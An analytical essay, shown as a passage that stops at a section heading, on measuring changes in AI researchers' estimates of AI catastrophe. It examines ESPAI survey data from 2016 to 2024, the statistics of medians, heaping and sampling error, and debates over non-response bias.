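# Did AI researchers become more pessimistic between 2023 and 2025? Expert estimates of AI catastrophe and how to measure their change

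## What is meant by a researcher's pessimism about AI

For some years, AI researchers, trained forecasters and members of online forums have estimated the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People who give a high p(doom) are usually considered pessimists, and rising estimates would suggest that a field has become more pessimistic. Whether the estimates rose between 2023 and 2025 depends a good deal on what each one referred to.

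A researcher who gives a p(doom) of 10% believes that an AI catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the harms AI could do, points out that there is no standard method for arriving at the figure. Nobody can check a single p(doom) against events, and even a catastrophe would not prove an estimate of 10% wrong. But we can still measure a trend by asking the same people again two years later, provided the number means the same thing both times.

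### The event, the time limit and the condition

The term p(doom), meaning the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe, often does not have the same meaning from one person to the next. In the LessWrong essay *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) lists several incompatible readings of the term and recommends dropping it. Two p(doom) figures are comparable only if they refer to the same event, use the same time limit and assume the same condition.

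"Doom" can refer to very different events. In the philosophical study *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four: extinction, near-extinction (a drastic fall in population over thousands of years), loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and loss of control (AI systems hold political power but may leave people free in their private lives). They count all but loss of control as existential, and note that doom is less probable under a stricter definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats irreversible collapse of civilisation as a separate endpoint and says that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster. "Catastrophe" can be even broader, and Grey and Segerie use it for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population and allow eventual recovery.

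People who expect much the same future can give very different values of p(doom) if they define doom differently. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined one person who says 90%, meaning disempowerment, and another who says 5%, meaning only that people are killed, although he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely. People can also give the same number while fearing different outcomes. In *taboo p doom*, another LessWrong discussion, a participant described two such people, one of whom fears the physical destruction of humanity while the other fears a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies.

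A survey designer can at least fix the wording of a question. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, includes a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". But this phrase, "extinction or disempowerment" for short, covers two outcomes, so a respondent who comes to fear extinction less and disempowerment more may give the same answer as before.

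Time limits vary even more widely than events. King found people using p(doom) for death within five to ten years and for death within 80 to 200 years. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take the usual meaning to be extinction within the 21st century, while Cappelen and colleagues think in terms of a few thousand years. Grey and Segerie complain that many experts specify no period. A longer period cannot lower the probability, since every catastrophe before 2050 is also a catastrophe before 2100. Another commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* observed that some people doubt that current language models lead to human-level AI but expect human-level AI to be hard to control, and so may give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. With a fixed date, the period also shrinks as time passes. "By 2030" left seven years in 2023 and five in 2025, so giving the same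 answer in both years does not quite express an unchanged view.

An estimate can also be conditional, meaning that it assumes something else happens first. Growiec and Prettner distinguish unconditional p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the probability of doom given transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans. The conditional figure excludes any doubt about whether such AI will arrive.

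Other conditions concern what people do about the danger. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post about objections by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends separating the risk if someone soon builds superintelligence with present techniques from the overall risk. The overall risk takes into account the chance that governments intervene or that methods improve. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with exactly today's techniques, so the conditional figure could badly overstate the danger if people quote it as a forecast. That worry is fair, and it is a reason to record the condition along with the number.

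### Three beliefs inside one number

"Pessimism" about AI can refer to at least three beliefs: that catastrophe is likely, that alignment is hard, and that powerful AI is near. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. A person's alignment odds are the probability they give to solving it in time to avoid catastrophe. Someone can hold either of the last two beliefs without the other. For example, a researcher may expect powerful AI within five years but think alignment is easy.

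A short identity ties these beliefs together. Assume that only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe in question. A catastrophe by some date T then requires that advanced AI has arrived by T, and so:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(advanced AI by T) × P(catastrophe by T given advanced AI by T)

The two factors can be multiplied even if they are not independent, because the conditional risk already assumes arrival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns, however, that the chances of avoiding each separate endpoint cannot generally be multiplied together. Cappelen and colleagues build their argument on the same two steps, that AI becomes extremely powerful and that, if it does, it destroys humanity. On their account, the first step fails if science hits a barrier or humanity bans the research. The second fails if the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect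 and disable the dangerous ones.

Suppose that in 2023 a researcher puts the probability of advanced AI by 2050 at 0.6, and the probability of catastrophe by 2050 if it arrives at 0.15. Her total risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9%. Two years later, fast progress has raised her first estimate to 0.8, and encouraging results in alignment research have lowered her second to 0.12. Her total is now 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, or 9.6%. Anyone who recorded only the total would count her as slightly more pessimistic, even though she now thinks advanced AI is less likely to lead to catastrophe if it arrives. Her second estimate would have had to fall below 0.1125 for the total to go down.

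High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date by which ESPAI respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. A shift like that raises total risk even if nobody changes their mind about alignment.

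Conditional risk is also an imperfect measure of the odds of solving alignment, so it is better to ask about those odds directly. Terrorists could use perfectly obedient AI to cause a catastrophe without any failure of alignment, and good monitoring could prevent a catastrophe even if alignment remained unsolved. If the question asks about catastrophe before 2050, the answer also depends on when advanced AI arrives, because arrival in 2030 instead of 2045 leaves twenty years for things to go wrong instead of five. Asking about catastrophe "within ten years of advanced AI" removes the timing problem.

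Field (2025) asked about several of these beliefs separately in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where 111 respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, AI safety researchers disagreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to worry about (1.86), and disagreed more strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57) and that people can always just turn misbehaving AIs off (1.29). Academics averaged near the middle on all three. A single scale of pessimism would hide how industry professionals differed from academics. Industry professionals were a little less inclined to call AGI too distant to worry about (2.93 against 3.18) but more inclined to call the risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27).

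These data are limited. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, about eighteen respondents worked in industry, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship. Field's results also show a difference between being concerned about catastrophe and thinking it probable. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have held both views.

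### Whose views, and which average

Records of such beliefs exist for four groups. The largest is researchers who publish at machine-learning venues (conferences and journals). The 2023 ESPAI surveyed 2,778 of them from six venues. The second is AI safety researchers, who work on alignment and related problems. The third is people who answer polls on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The fourth is trained forecasters, including superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments but may know little about AI. The groups overlap, since a safety researcher may also publish at a leading conference and answer forum polls.

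No group of experts is an obvious authority on AI catastrophe. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers know the technology and the history of its progress but may lack forecasting skill. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* calls it silly to defer to mainstream experts on this subject because so many of them pay little attention to the arguments. Field's findings partly support that complaint. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Unfamiliarity may keep people from worrying, but it is equally possible that worried people read more about the risks. Safety researchers are the clearest example, since many chose the field because they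 were worried.

Within any group, the choice of average matters because the answers are skewed, with many people giving small numbers and a few giving very large ones. Suppose nine people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 75%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is about 14.3%. The 2023 ESPAI results were nearly the same, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. If the most worried person drops from 75% to 30%, the mean falls to 9.3% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the middle person goes from 5% to 10%, the median doubles while the mean barely moves. Because people like round numbers, a median can easily jump this way, so anyone reporting a rise or fall in pessimism needs to say which average moved.

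The identity also holds for each person but need not hold for a group's averages. If one respondent gives an arrival probability of 0.2 and a conditional risk of 0.05, and another gives 0.8 and 0.45, their total risks are 1% and 36%, with a mean of 18.5%. Multiplying the mean arrival probability by the mean conditional risk gives 12.5%. When the people who expect AI soonest also think it most dangerous, as Field's safety researchers seem to, multiplying the means understates the group's mean total risk.

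Measured pessimism also depends on how researchers collect the answers. In a repeated cross-section, such as ESPAI, they put the same questions to a fresh sample each time. In a panel, they return to the same people. If half the members of a field give an estimate of 5% and half give 15%, the mean is 10%. If the next sample contains three people from the more worried half for every one from the other, the mean rises to 12.5% although nobody has changed their mind. Using a panel avoids this problem, but it loses people who stop replying and misses everyone who joined the field later. The risk of such a shift applies to ESPAI, which expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, though Grace and colleagues found no notable effect of the wider selection on opinion.

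### Why comparisons usually start in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic soon had their own chatbots. Also in March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts that its signatories asked for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments. In May, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union were beginning to discuss regulation.

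The term p(doom) spread in the same months. It seems to have originated in a 2009 comment on LessWrong and stayed mostly within that community until GPT-4 appeared and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the dangers. By January 2024 King was calling it a shibboleth, a word that members of a subculture use to recognise each other, and Yudkowsky has compared its social role to that of an astrological sign. If they are right, some people adjust the number they state in public to suit the people around them, and a change in stated figures may not reflect a change in belief.

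2023 is a convenient baseline because AI Impacts ran a survey that autumn with about four times as many participants as the year before, but it is a late one. The previous survey took place in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. A researcher whom GPT-4 alarmed in spring 2023 would already be alarmed at the baseline, and so would show no change between 2023 and 2025.

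## Four surveys of machine-learning authors, 2016 to 2024

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions have hardly changed, so its results can be compared over time. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to its general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Much of the doubling comes from respondents' habit of answering in round numbers.

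The series also stops before 2025. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and, according to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, published them in September 2026. They can show how researchers' views changed in the fourteen months after October 2023, but not how researchers reacted to the events of 2025.

### Who received an invitation

For each survey, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The list of people invited is called the sampling frame.

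| Wave | Answers collected | Authors invited from | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | two venues | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | mid-2022 | two venues | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | six venues | 1,580 | 10% |

The two original venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains that her team wrote individually to every author it could contact, rather than choosing experts by its own judgment. The invitation obscured the survey's topic so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not be the first to accept. The team also paid respondents and sent them many reminders.

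Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 wave to people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Of these people, 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents. The response rate has fallen in every wave, which could distort comparisons between waves if it fell by different amounts among worried and unworried researchers.

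AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that it could ask more questions without making the survey longer for anyone. In 2023 about half of respondents received the general question about extinction or disempowerment, and the rest received one of two variants. The often-quoted 2023 mean of 14.4% comes from the variant with a 100-year limit. Random assignment keeps each smaller group representative of everyone who took part, but each result is less precise than it would be if all respondents had answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put the same question to an audience at Harvard, reports that the 2023 figures for the general question come from 1,321 people.

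### What the change of venues could have done

Adding four venues changed the population surveyed. NeurIPS and ICML concentrate on machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover artificial intelligence more broadly and attract people who work on planning, logic or multi-agent systems. If they worry less about AI than neural-network specialists do, including them would lower the average and could hide a real increase in worry between 2022 and 2023.

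The natural way to check whether adding venues affected the results is to compare authors from the two original venues with authors from the new ones within the 2023 sample, since both groups answered the same questions in the same month. Grace and colleagues concluded that the wider selection made no notable difference. The medians were 5% before and after the change, which is consistent with that conclusion but only weak evidence for it, because they would probably have stayed at 5% even if the newcomers had been somewhat less worried.

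The change of venues cannot explain the rise from 2023 to 2024, because AI Impacts used the same six venues in both years. The population surveyed may still have changed, because the people who publish at a venue change from year to year. The 2023 wave went to people who published in 2022, most of whom had finished their papers before ChatGPT came out. The 2024 wave went to people who published in 2023, some of whom may have entered the field because of ChatGPT. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues.

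### The risk answers

ESPAI has two main questions about catastrophe. In the older one, used since 2016, respondents suppose that HLMI exists and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst. Their answers are therefore conditional on HLMI. In the newer, general question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment. This question has no time limit and does not assume that HLMI arrives.

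| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given HLMI | median 5% | median 5% | median 5% | not in Portfolio.hu's account |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general question | not asked | median 5% | median 5%, mean 16.2% | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

In 2016, years before ChatGPT, most respondents were fairly optimistic about AI but still gave some probability to disaster. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median probabilities of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for one that is good on balance, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for one that is bad on balance and 5% for an extremely bad one. These add up to 80% because medians of separate sets of answers need not total 100%. Half of respondents thought that the argument for an intelligence explosion, a well-known route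 to disaster in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

Seven years later the median for an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Machine-learning researchers' opinions could nevertheless have changed a good deal during the years in which language models became useful, because the median can stay the same when many answers change. Suppose that 30% of respondents answer below 5%, 35% answer exactly 5% and 35% answer above 5%. If 14% of all respondents then moved from 5% to 20%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would rise by 2.1 percentage points.

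That is one reason to look at the shares of respondents above certain levels. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question. For 2024, Portfolio.hu combines the general question with its two variants. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The combined share giving at least 10% in 2024 is about as high as the highest share for any single question in 2023, which suggests that answers to at least some of the questions went up.

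Portfolio.hu does not give the share of respondents who answered 50% or more, but it cannot be higher than the 26% who answered at least 25%. Its figures agree with those in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, where the commentator Richard Hanania reads from a chart of the December 2024 results that a quarter of researchers put the probability at 1% or less, a quarter put it at 25% or more, and the median was 10%. Hanania takes this spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. The spread also makes a change of 2 points in the mean look small, since two researchers picked at random will often differ by 20 points.

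### How a median can double while the mean barely moves

People who estimate a probability without data tend to choose a round number such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, a pattern called heaping. Very few answer 7% or 8%, so the median of a large survey tends to stay on one round number for a long time and then jump to the next.

Suppose 100 researchers answer. Fifty-two give less than 10%, most of them exactly 5%, and the other 48 give 10% or more. Ranked from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. Now suppose three of those who answered 5% switch to 10% and the other 97 researchers keep their answers. That leaves 49 answers below 10%, so the 50th and 51st are both 10% and the median has doubled. The mean has risen by 3 × 5 ÷ 100, or 0.15 percentage points.

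The actual mean rose by 2.1 points, fourteen times as much as in this example. Moving people from 5% to 10% could produce that rise only if 42% of respondents moved. At least 37.8% of respondents were already at 10% or more in 2023. If the share at 10% or more on the general question in 2024 was close to the combined 51%, it grew by at most 13 points, and 13% of respondents moving up by 5 points would raise the mean by only 0.65 points. If the rise in the mean is real, most of it must therefore have come from other changes, such as a few people going from 10% to 50%.

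We cannot tell from two averages how individual opinions changed. A rise of 2.1 points could mean that every researcher became slightly more worried, or that one in twenty raised their estimate by 42 points while everyone else's stayed the same. In the second case, the typical researcher's opinion would hardly change, but a small group would have become very alarmed.

### Could the rise be chance?

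Each wave uses a different sample, so the results would differ slightly even if nobody in the field had changed their mind. Judging whether the change in 2024 exceeds this sampling error requires knowing how many people answered the general question. In 2023, 1,321 people did. If AI Impacts again gave the question to half of respondents, about 745 of the 1,489 people in the combined 2024 figures answered it.

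The sampling error of a mean also depends on how widely the answers spread. A mean of 18.3% with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% implies a standard deviation of roughly 24 points, because the top quarter of respondents must average above 50% to pull the overall mean so far above the median. If the spread was similar in 2023, the standard error of the difference between the two means is:

24 × √(1/1,321 + 1/745) ≈ 1.1 points

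The observed difference of 2.1 points is thus about 1.9 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 4.3 points. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. This is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but a standard deviation of 22 points would be enough for the difference to meet it, so narrowly missing it means little. The calculation also treats the two samples as independent, although some people probably answered both surveys. Because a person's two answers tend to be similar, this overlap would make the difference a little more reliable than calculated.

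The evidence from the median is weaker. With 745 answers, sampling error extends about 3.6 percentage points either side of the median, from the 46th percentile to the 54th. If 49% of respondents to the general question gave less than 10%, as in the combined 2024 figures, then the 46th percentile is below 10% and probably at 5%. The true median among all the authors AI Impacts might have sampled could therefore still have been 5% in December 2024. If half the field gave estimates below 10% and half gave 10% or more, two successive surveys would show a median of 5% and then 10% about one time in four, without any change of opinion.

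A better test would compare the shares of respondents who gave at least 10% in 2023 and 2024. For the general question, the 2023 share was at least 37.8%, the lowest for any question, and at most 50%, because the median answer was 5%. With these sample sizes, a difference must exceed about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. If the 2024 share was 51%, the rise would be significant only if the 2023 share was below about 46.5%.

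The most likely explanation is a small real increase. The mean, the median and the share above 10% all rose, but they come from the same respondents, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. These calculations also account only for random sampling error. Nine in ten invited researchers did not reply in 2024, and if they differ from the respondents, a larger sample would not correct the bias.

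### Earlier dates for human-level AI

Expectations about timing have changed much more than estimates of risk. In 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2061, 45 years away. By December 2024 they had moved that date to 2042, 18 years away. The expected wait therefore shortened by 27 years, of which eight are the passage of time and 19 are a revision of the forecast. AI Impacts seems to regard this as a main result, since the title of its report on the 2024 wave ends with "sooner than we thought".

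Most of the revision happened between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved by twelve years. It had moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, and it moved by another five between 2023 and 2024. (The journal version of the 2023 paper, by Korzekwa, Grace and others, gives the 2023 shift as thirteen years, which would make the 2022 date 2060 instead of 2059.) These dates are conditional on science continuing without disruption, so they leave out the chance that a war or a ban delays the technology.

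AI Impacts says that fourteen months separated the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another fourteen passed between October 2023 and December 2024, so the two intervals are easy to compare. In the first, the HLMI estimate came twelve years closer, while both risk medians stayed at 5%. In the second, it came five years closer, and the general risk median rose to 10%. If researchers had simply become more worried as HLMI came nearer, we would expect the larger increase in risk estimates in the first interval. Worry may have risen then but been hidden by heaping, or researchers may have needed time to think about what the earlier dates implied.

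Earlier expected dates for HLMI raise total risk on a question with a deadline, such as catastrophe by 2050, but the general question has no deadline. A researcher who is sure HLMI will come eventually has no reason to change her answer when she expects it sooner, unless she thinks people will have less time to solve alignment. In that case she has become more pessimistic about alignment as well as timing.

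Answers to another ESPAI question show that the dates are less reliable than they look. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. This milestone seems close to HLMI, but respondents give far later dates for it. The year for a 50% chance was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Even the 2024 survey puts this milestone 56 years after HLMI, and Portfolio.hu reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. I would still trust the direction of change more than any of the dates, because both series moved earlier, with the larger shift between 2022 and 2023.

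### The preferred pace of development

If researchers had become much more afraid of AI, we might expect more of them to want its development to slow down. ESPAI asks what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the future over the next five years. Portfolio.hu reports that in 2024, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current pace. The median p(doom) had supposedly doubled by then, yet as many respondents favored a faster pace as a slower one.

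The largest reported change was in the share who preferred a "much slower" pace, which rose from 5% to 9%. This would fit the possibility that a small minority became considerably more alarmed, which could raise the mean probability of catastrophe noticeably without much effect on the median. To check this, AI Impacts could compare the risk estimates of respondents who want a much slower pace with those of everyone else. It would need to do so for both years, since the people who already wanted a much slower pace in 2023 may have had high estimates then too.

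Researchers' preferences about the pace of AI progress depend on more than their p(doom). A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may want faster progress because she expects cures for diseases or worries that a rival country will get there first, while one who puts it at 1% may want slower progress because she worries about unemployment. Support for safety research was much broader than support for slowing down. In 2024, 72% of respondents favoured more or much more safety research.

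The same respondents worried more about ordinary harms than about catastrophe. Portfolio.hu lists the scenarios they thought deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first at 83%, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 77%. Powerful AI with badly set goals concerned 46% of respondents to that degree, while about half gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. Some of that half may expect the danger to come later than thirty years from now, or to come from people who misuse AI that works as intended. Others may have written down 10% to mean "unlikely".

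## Who answers the surveys and who does not

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts could reach in 2023 did not take part in its survey, and in 2024 about 90% did not. Critics suspect that worried researchers reply more often than unworried ones, which would make the field look more worried than it is. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has good evidence that this bias is not huge. But even a modest bias would mean that the median for the whole field is below 5%, and a small change in the bias between waves could produce the rise from 2023 to 2024 even if nobody changed their mind.

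Surveys lose answers in two ways. Unit non-response means that an invited person does not take part at all, and item non-response means that a participant skips a question or quits before reaching it. Neither distorts the results unless the missing people would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues give enough detail about the 2023 wave to see where it lost people:

| Stage of the 2023 survey | People |
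|---|---|
| Authors at the six venues | about 21,800 |
| Authors with a known email address | 20,066 |
| Authors with a working address | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

Of the 15,681 people with a working address who did not take part, about 97% never opened the survey. The questions therefore did not put them off, unless they already knew or guessed what AI Impacts would ask.

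### The critics

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, looked at the questions and declined to answer them. He explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them take an "existential-risk perspective". Some ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. If researchers who share his view tend to decline, the survey misses some of the people most likely to give low estimates.

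People who dislike the questions sometimes answer them anyway. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally does not answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Junior researchers may well be overrepresented, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

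Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A commenter called lilly argued that a response rate of 15% was too low to show what AI researchers think. She said that leading medical journals expect response rates above 60% or 65%, and suspected that researchers who were not concerned about AI had not bothered to open the survey. Grace asked where lilly had got the idea that many researchers are unconcerned, and why that source should be less biased than the survey. Lilly replied that it came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the views of friends and colleagues in the field, though these are not a random sample of the field either.

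Grace and colleagues defend the 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 15% rate is therefore ordinary for a survey of this size, but the results could still be biased. The response rate limits how large the bias could be, and the actual bias depends on how strongly people's opinions affect whether they reply.

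This effect can be very strong when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a version of the general question about extinction or disempowerment to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI authors surveyed in 2023. Some of that gap may come from the answer format, a small change in the question and the two years between the surveys, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are more likely to be worried about it.

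### Grace's reply

AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by concealing the topic. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". Some people may still have recognised AI Impacts or guessed its interests from the organisations named in the email. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The response rate before reminders was 8% to 9% for every combination. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, but if some of the names had strongly attracted worried researchers, the response rates should have differed more.

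AI Impacts also paid respondents, which gave researchers a reason to take part whatever they thought about AI. In 2023 it offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each 5% of the invitation list. The paid group replied substantially more often, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50. Lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying each of them $100, but Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and it had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

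Item non-response was also low in 2023. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, and 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace considers a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% of participants quit early and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the last extinction question. The medians for both types of extinction question would still be 5%.

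The 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing are a bigger problem. Grace considers the possible bias small because these people could see only three pages without answering, and only the third mentioned extinction. Most of them therefore probably didn't leave because of extinction. But if all of them had stayed and given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%, and the median would have dropped below 5%.

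Grace accepts that some people decline because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they did not want such research to encourage a slowdown of AI or draw attention away from other problems. Grace doubts that such people make up as much as 10% of non-respondents. If they did, and all of them would have answered below 5%, the share answering at least 5% would be 53% instead of 58% and the median would not change, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

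AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many non-respondents to compare them with respondents. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten invited researchers was a woman, so this had little effect on the overall results. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation made the field look slightly less worried. These comparisons suggest that differences in participation by gender and place of study caused little bias, but they cannot show whether, among men educated in Europe for example, those who replied were more worried than those who did not.

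Grace's best argument against selection bias rests on a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as among all respondents. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn others about it.

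Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject, and this group probably included most of the AI safety researchers who took part. Even if everyone in this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, removing them all would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 58% to 53%. That is still more than half, so an influx of AI safety researchers cannot explain the median of 5%.

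Researchers who had thought little about AI risk but found it plausible may still have been more willing to finish a survey about the future than those who found the subject silly. The second group would then be missing from every category of respondents, including the one Grace examined. Comparing medians can also miss a real difference between two groups, because many respondents answered exactly 5%.

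### How much bias it would take

Suppose that 15% of the invited researchers respond and 45% of respondents give a probability of at least 10%, which is near the middle of the 38% to 51% found in 2023. These respondents make up about 7% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.45). The share for the whole group is then 7% if no non-respondents would have given 10% or more, and 92% (7% + 85%) if all of them would have. Without some assumption about the non-respondents, the survey shows only that the true share lies somewhere in this range. For 2024, with a 10% response rate and 51% of respondents giving at least 10%, the range is 5% to 95%.

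Neither end of the range is plausible, because people's opinions would have to determine almost completely whether they reply. But inviting ten times as many people would not narrow the range.

The median of 5% is easier to overturn than its stability suggests. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. For the median of everyone invited to be at least 5%, half of them must do so, and the share q required among non-respondents follows from:

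0.15 × 0.578 + 0.85 × q = 0.5

This gives q ≈ 0.49, so the median falls below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would answer 5% or more. That is only nine points below the share among respondents. Response rates of 17.3% in the more worried half and 12.7% in the less worried half, a ratio of about 1.4, would be enough to produce this gap.

A ratio of 1.4 is close to what Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended the survey against lilly's criticism, expected. He thought the ratio would be nearer 1.5, about the size of the largest differences between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry. He found a threefold or even twofold difference implausible for a survey that hid its topic. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the 40% or so of respondents who gave at least 10% would represent only about 20% of the field. At a ratio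 of 1.5, the true share would be about 30% if worried researchers replied more often, or 50% if they replied less often. But if they replied more often, a ratio of 1.5 would also be more than enough to bring the median for an extremely bad outcome below 5%.

So even if Christiano is right that the bias is moderate, the headline could be wrong about the typical researcher. The error would be limited, though. With a ratio of 1.5, about 48% of the field would still give at least 5%, and the median would probably drop to 2% or 3%. Whatever the non-respondents think, more than 1,500 published AI researchers gave at least 5%, so it is clearly false that hardly anyone in the field takes the danger seriously.

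Other surveys provide a rough check. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others that used the same five outcomes and invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. About 20% took part, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2016, with a similar response rate, and found a median of 5%. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, or different people may have replied, but either way the median among machine-learning authors is not always 5%.

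Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI do not seem unusually pessimistic. Of these, 68% thought that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. In a poll of 216 computer science professors that year by The Generation Lab, a polling firm, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up.

### Why a steady bias matters less for a trend

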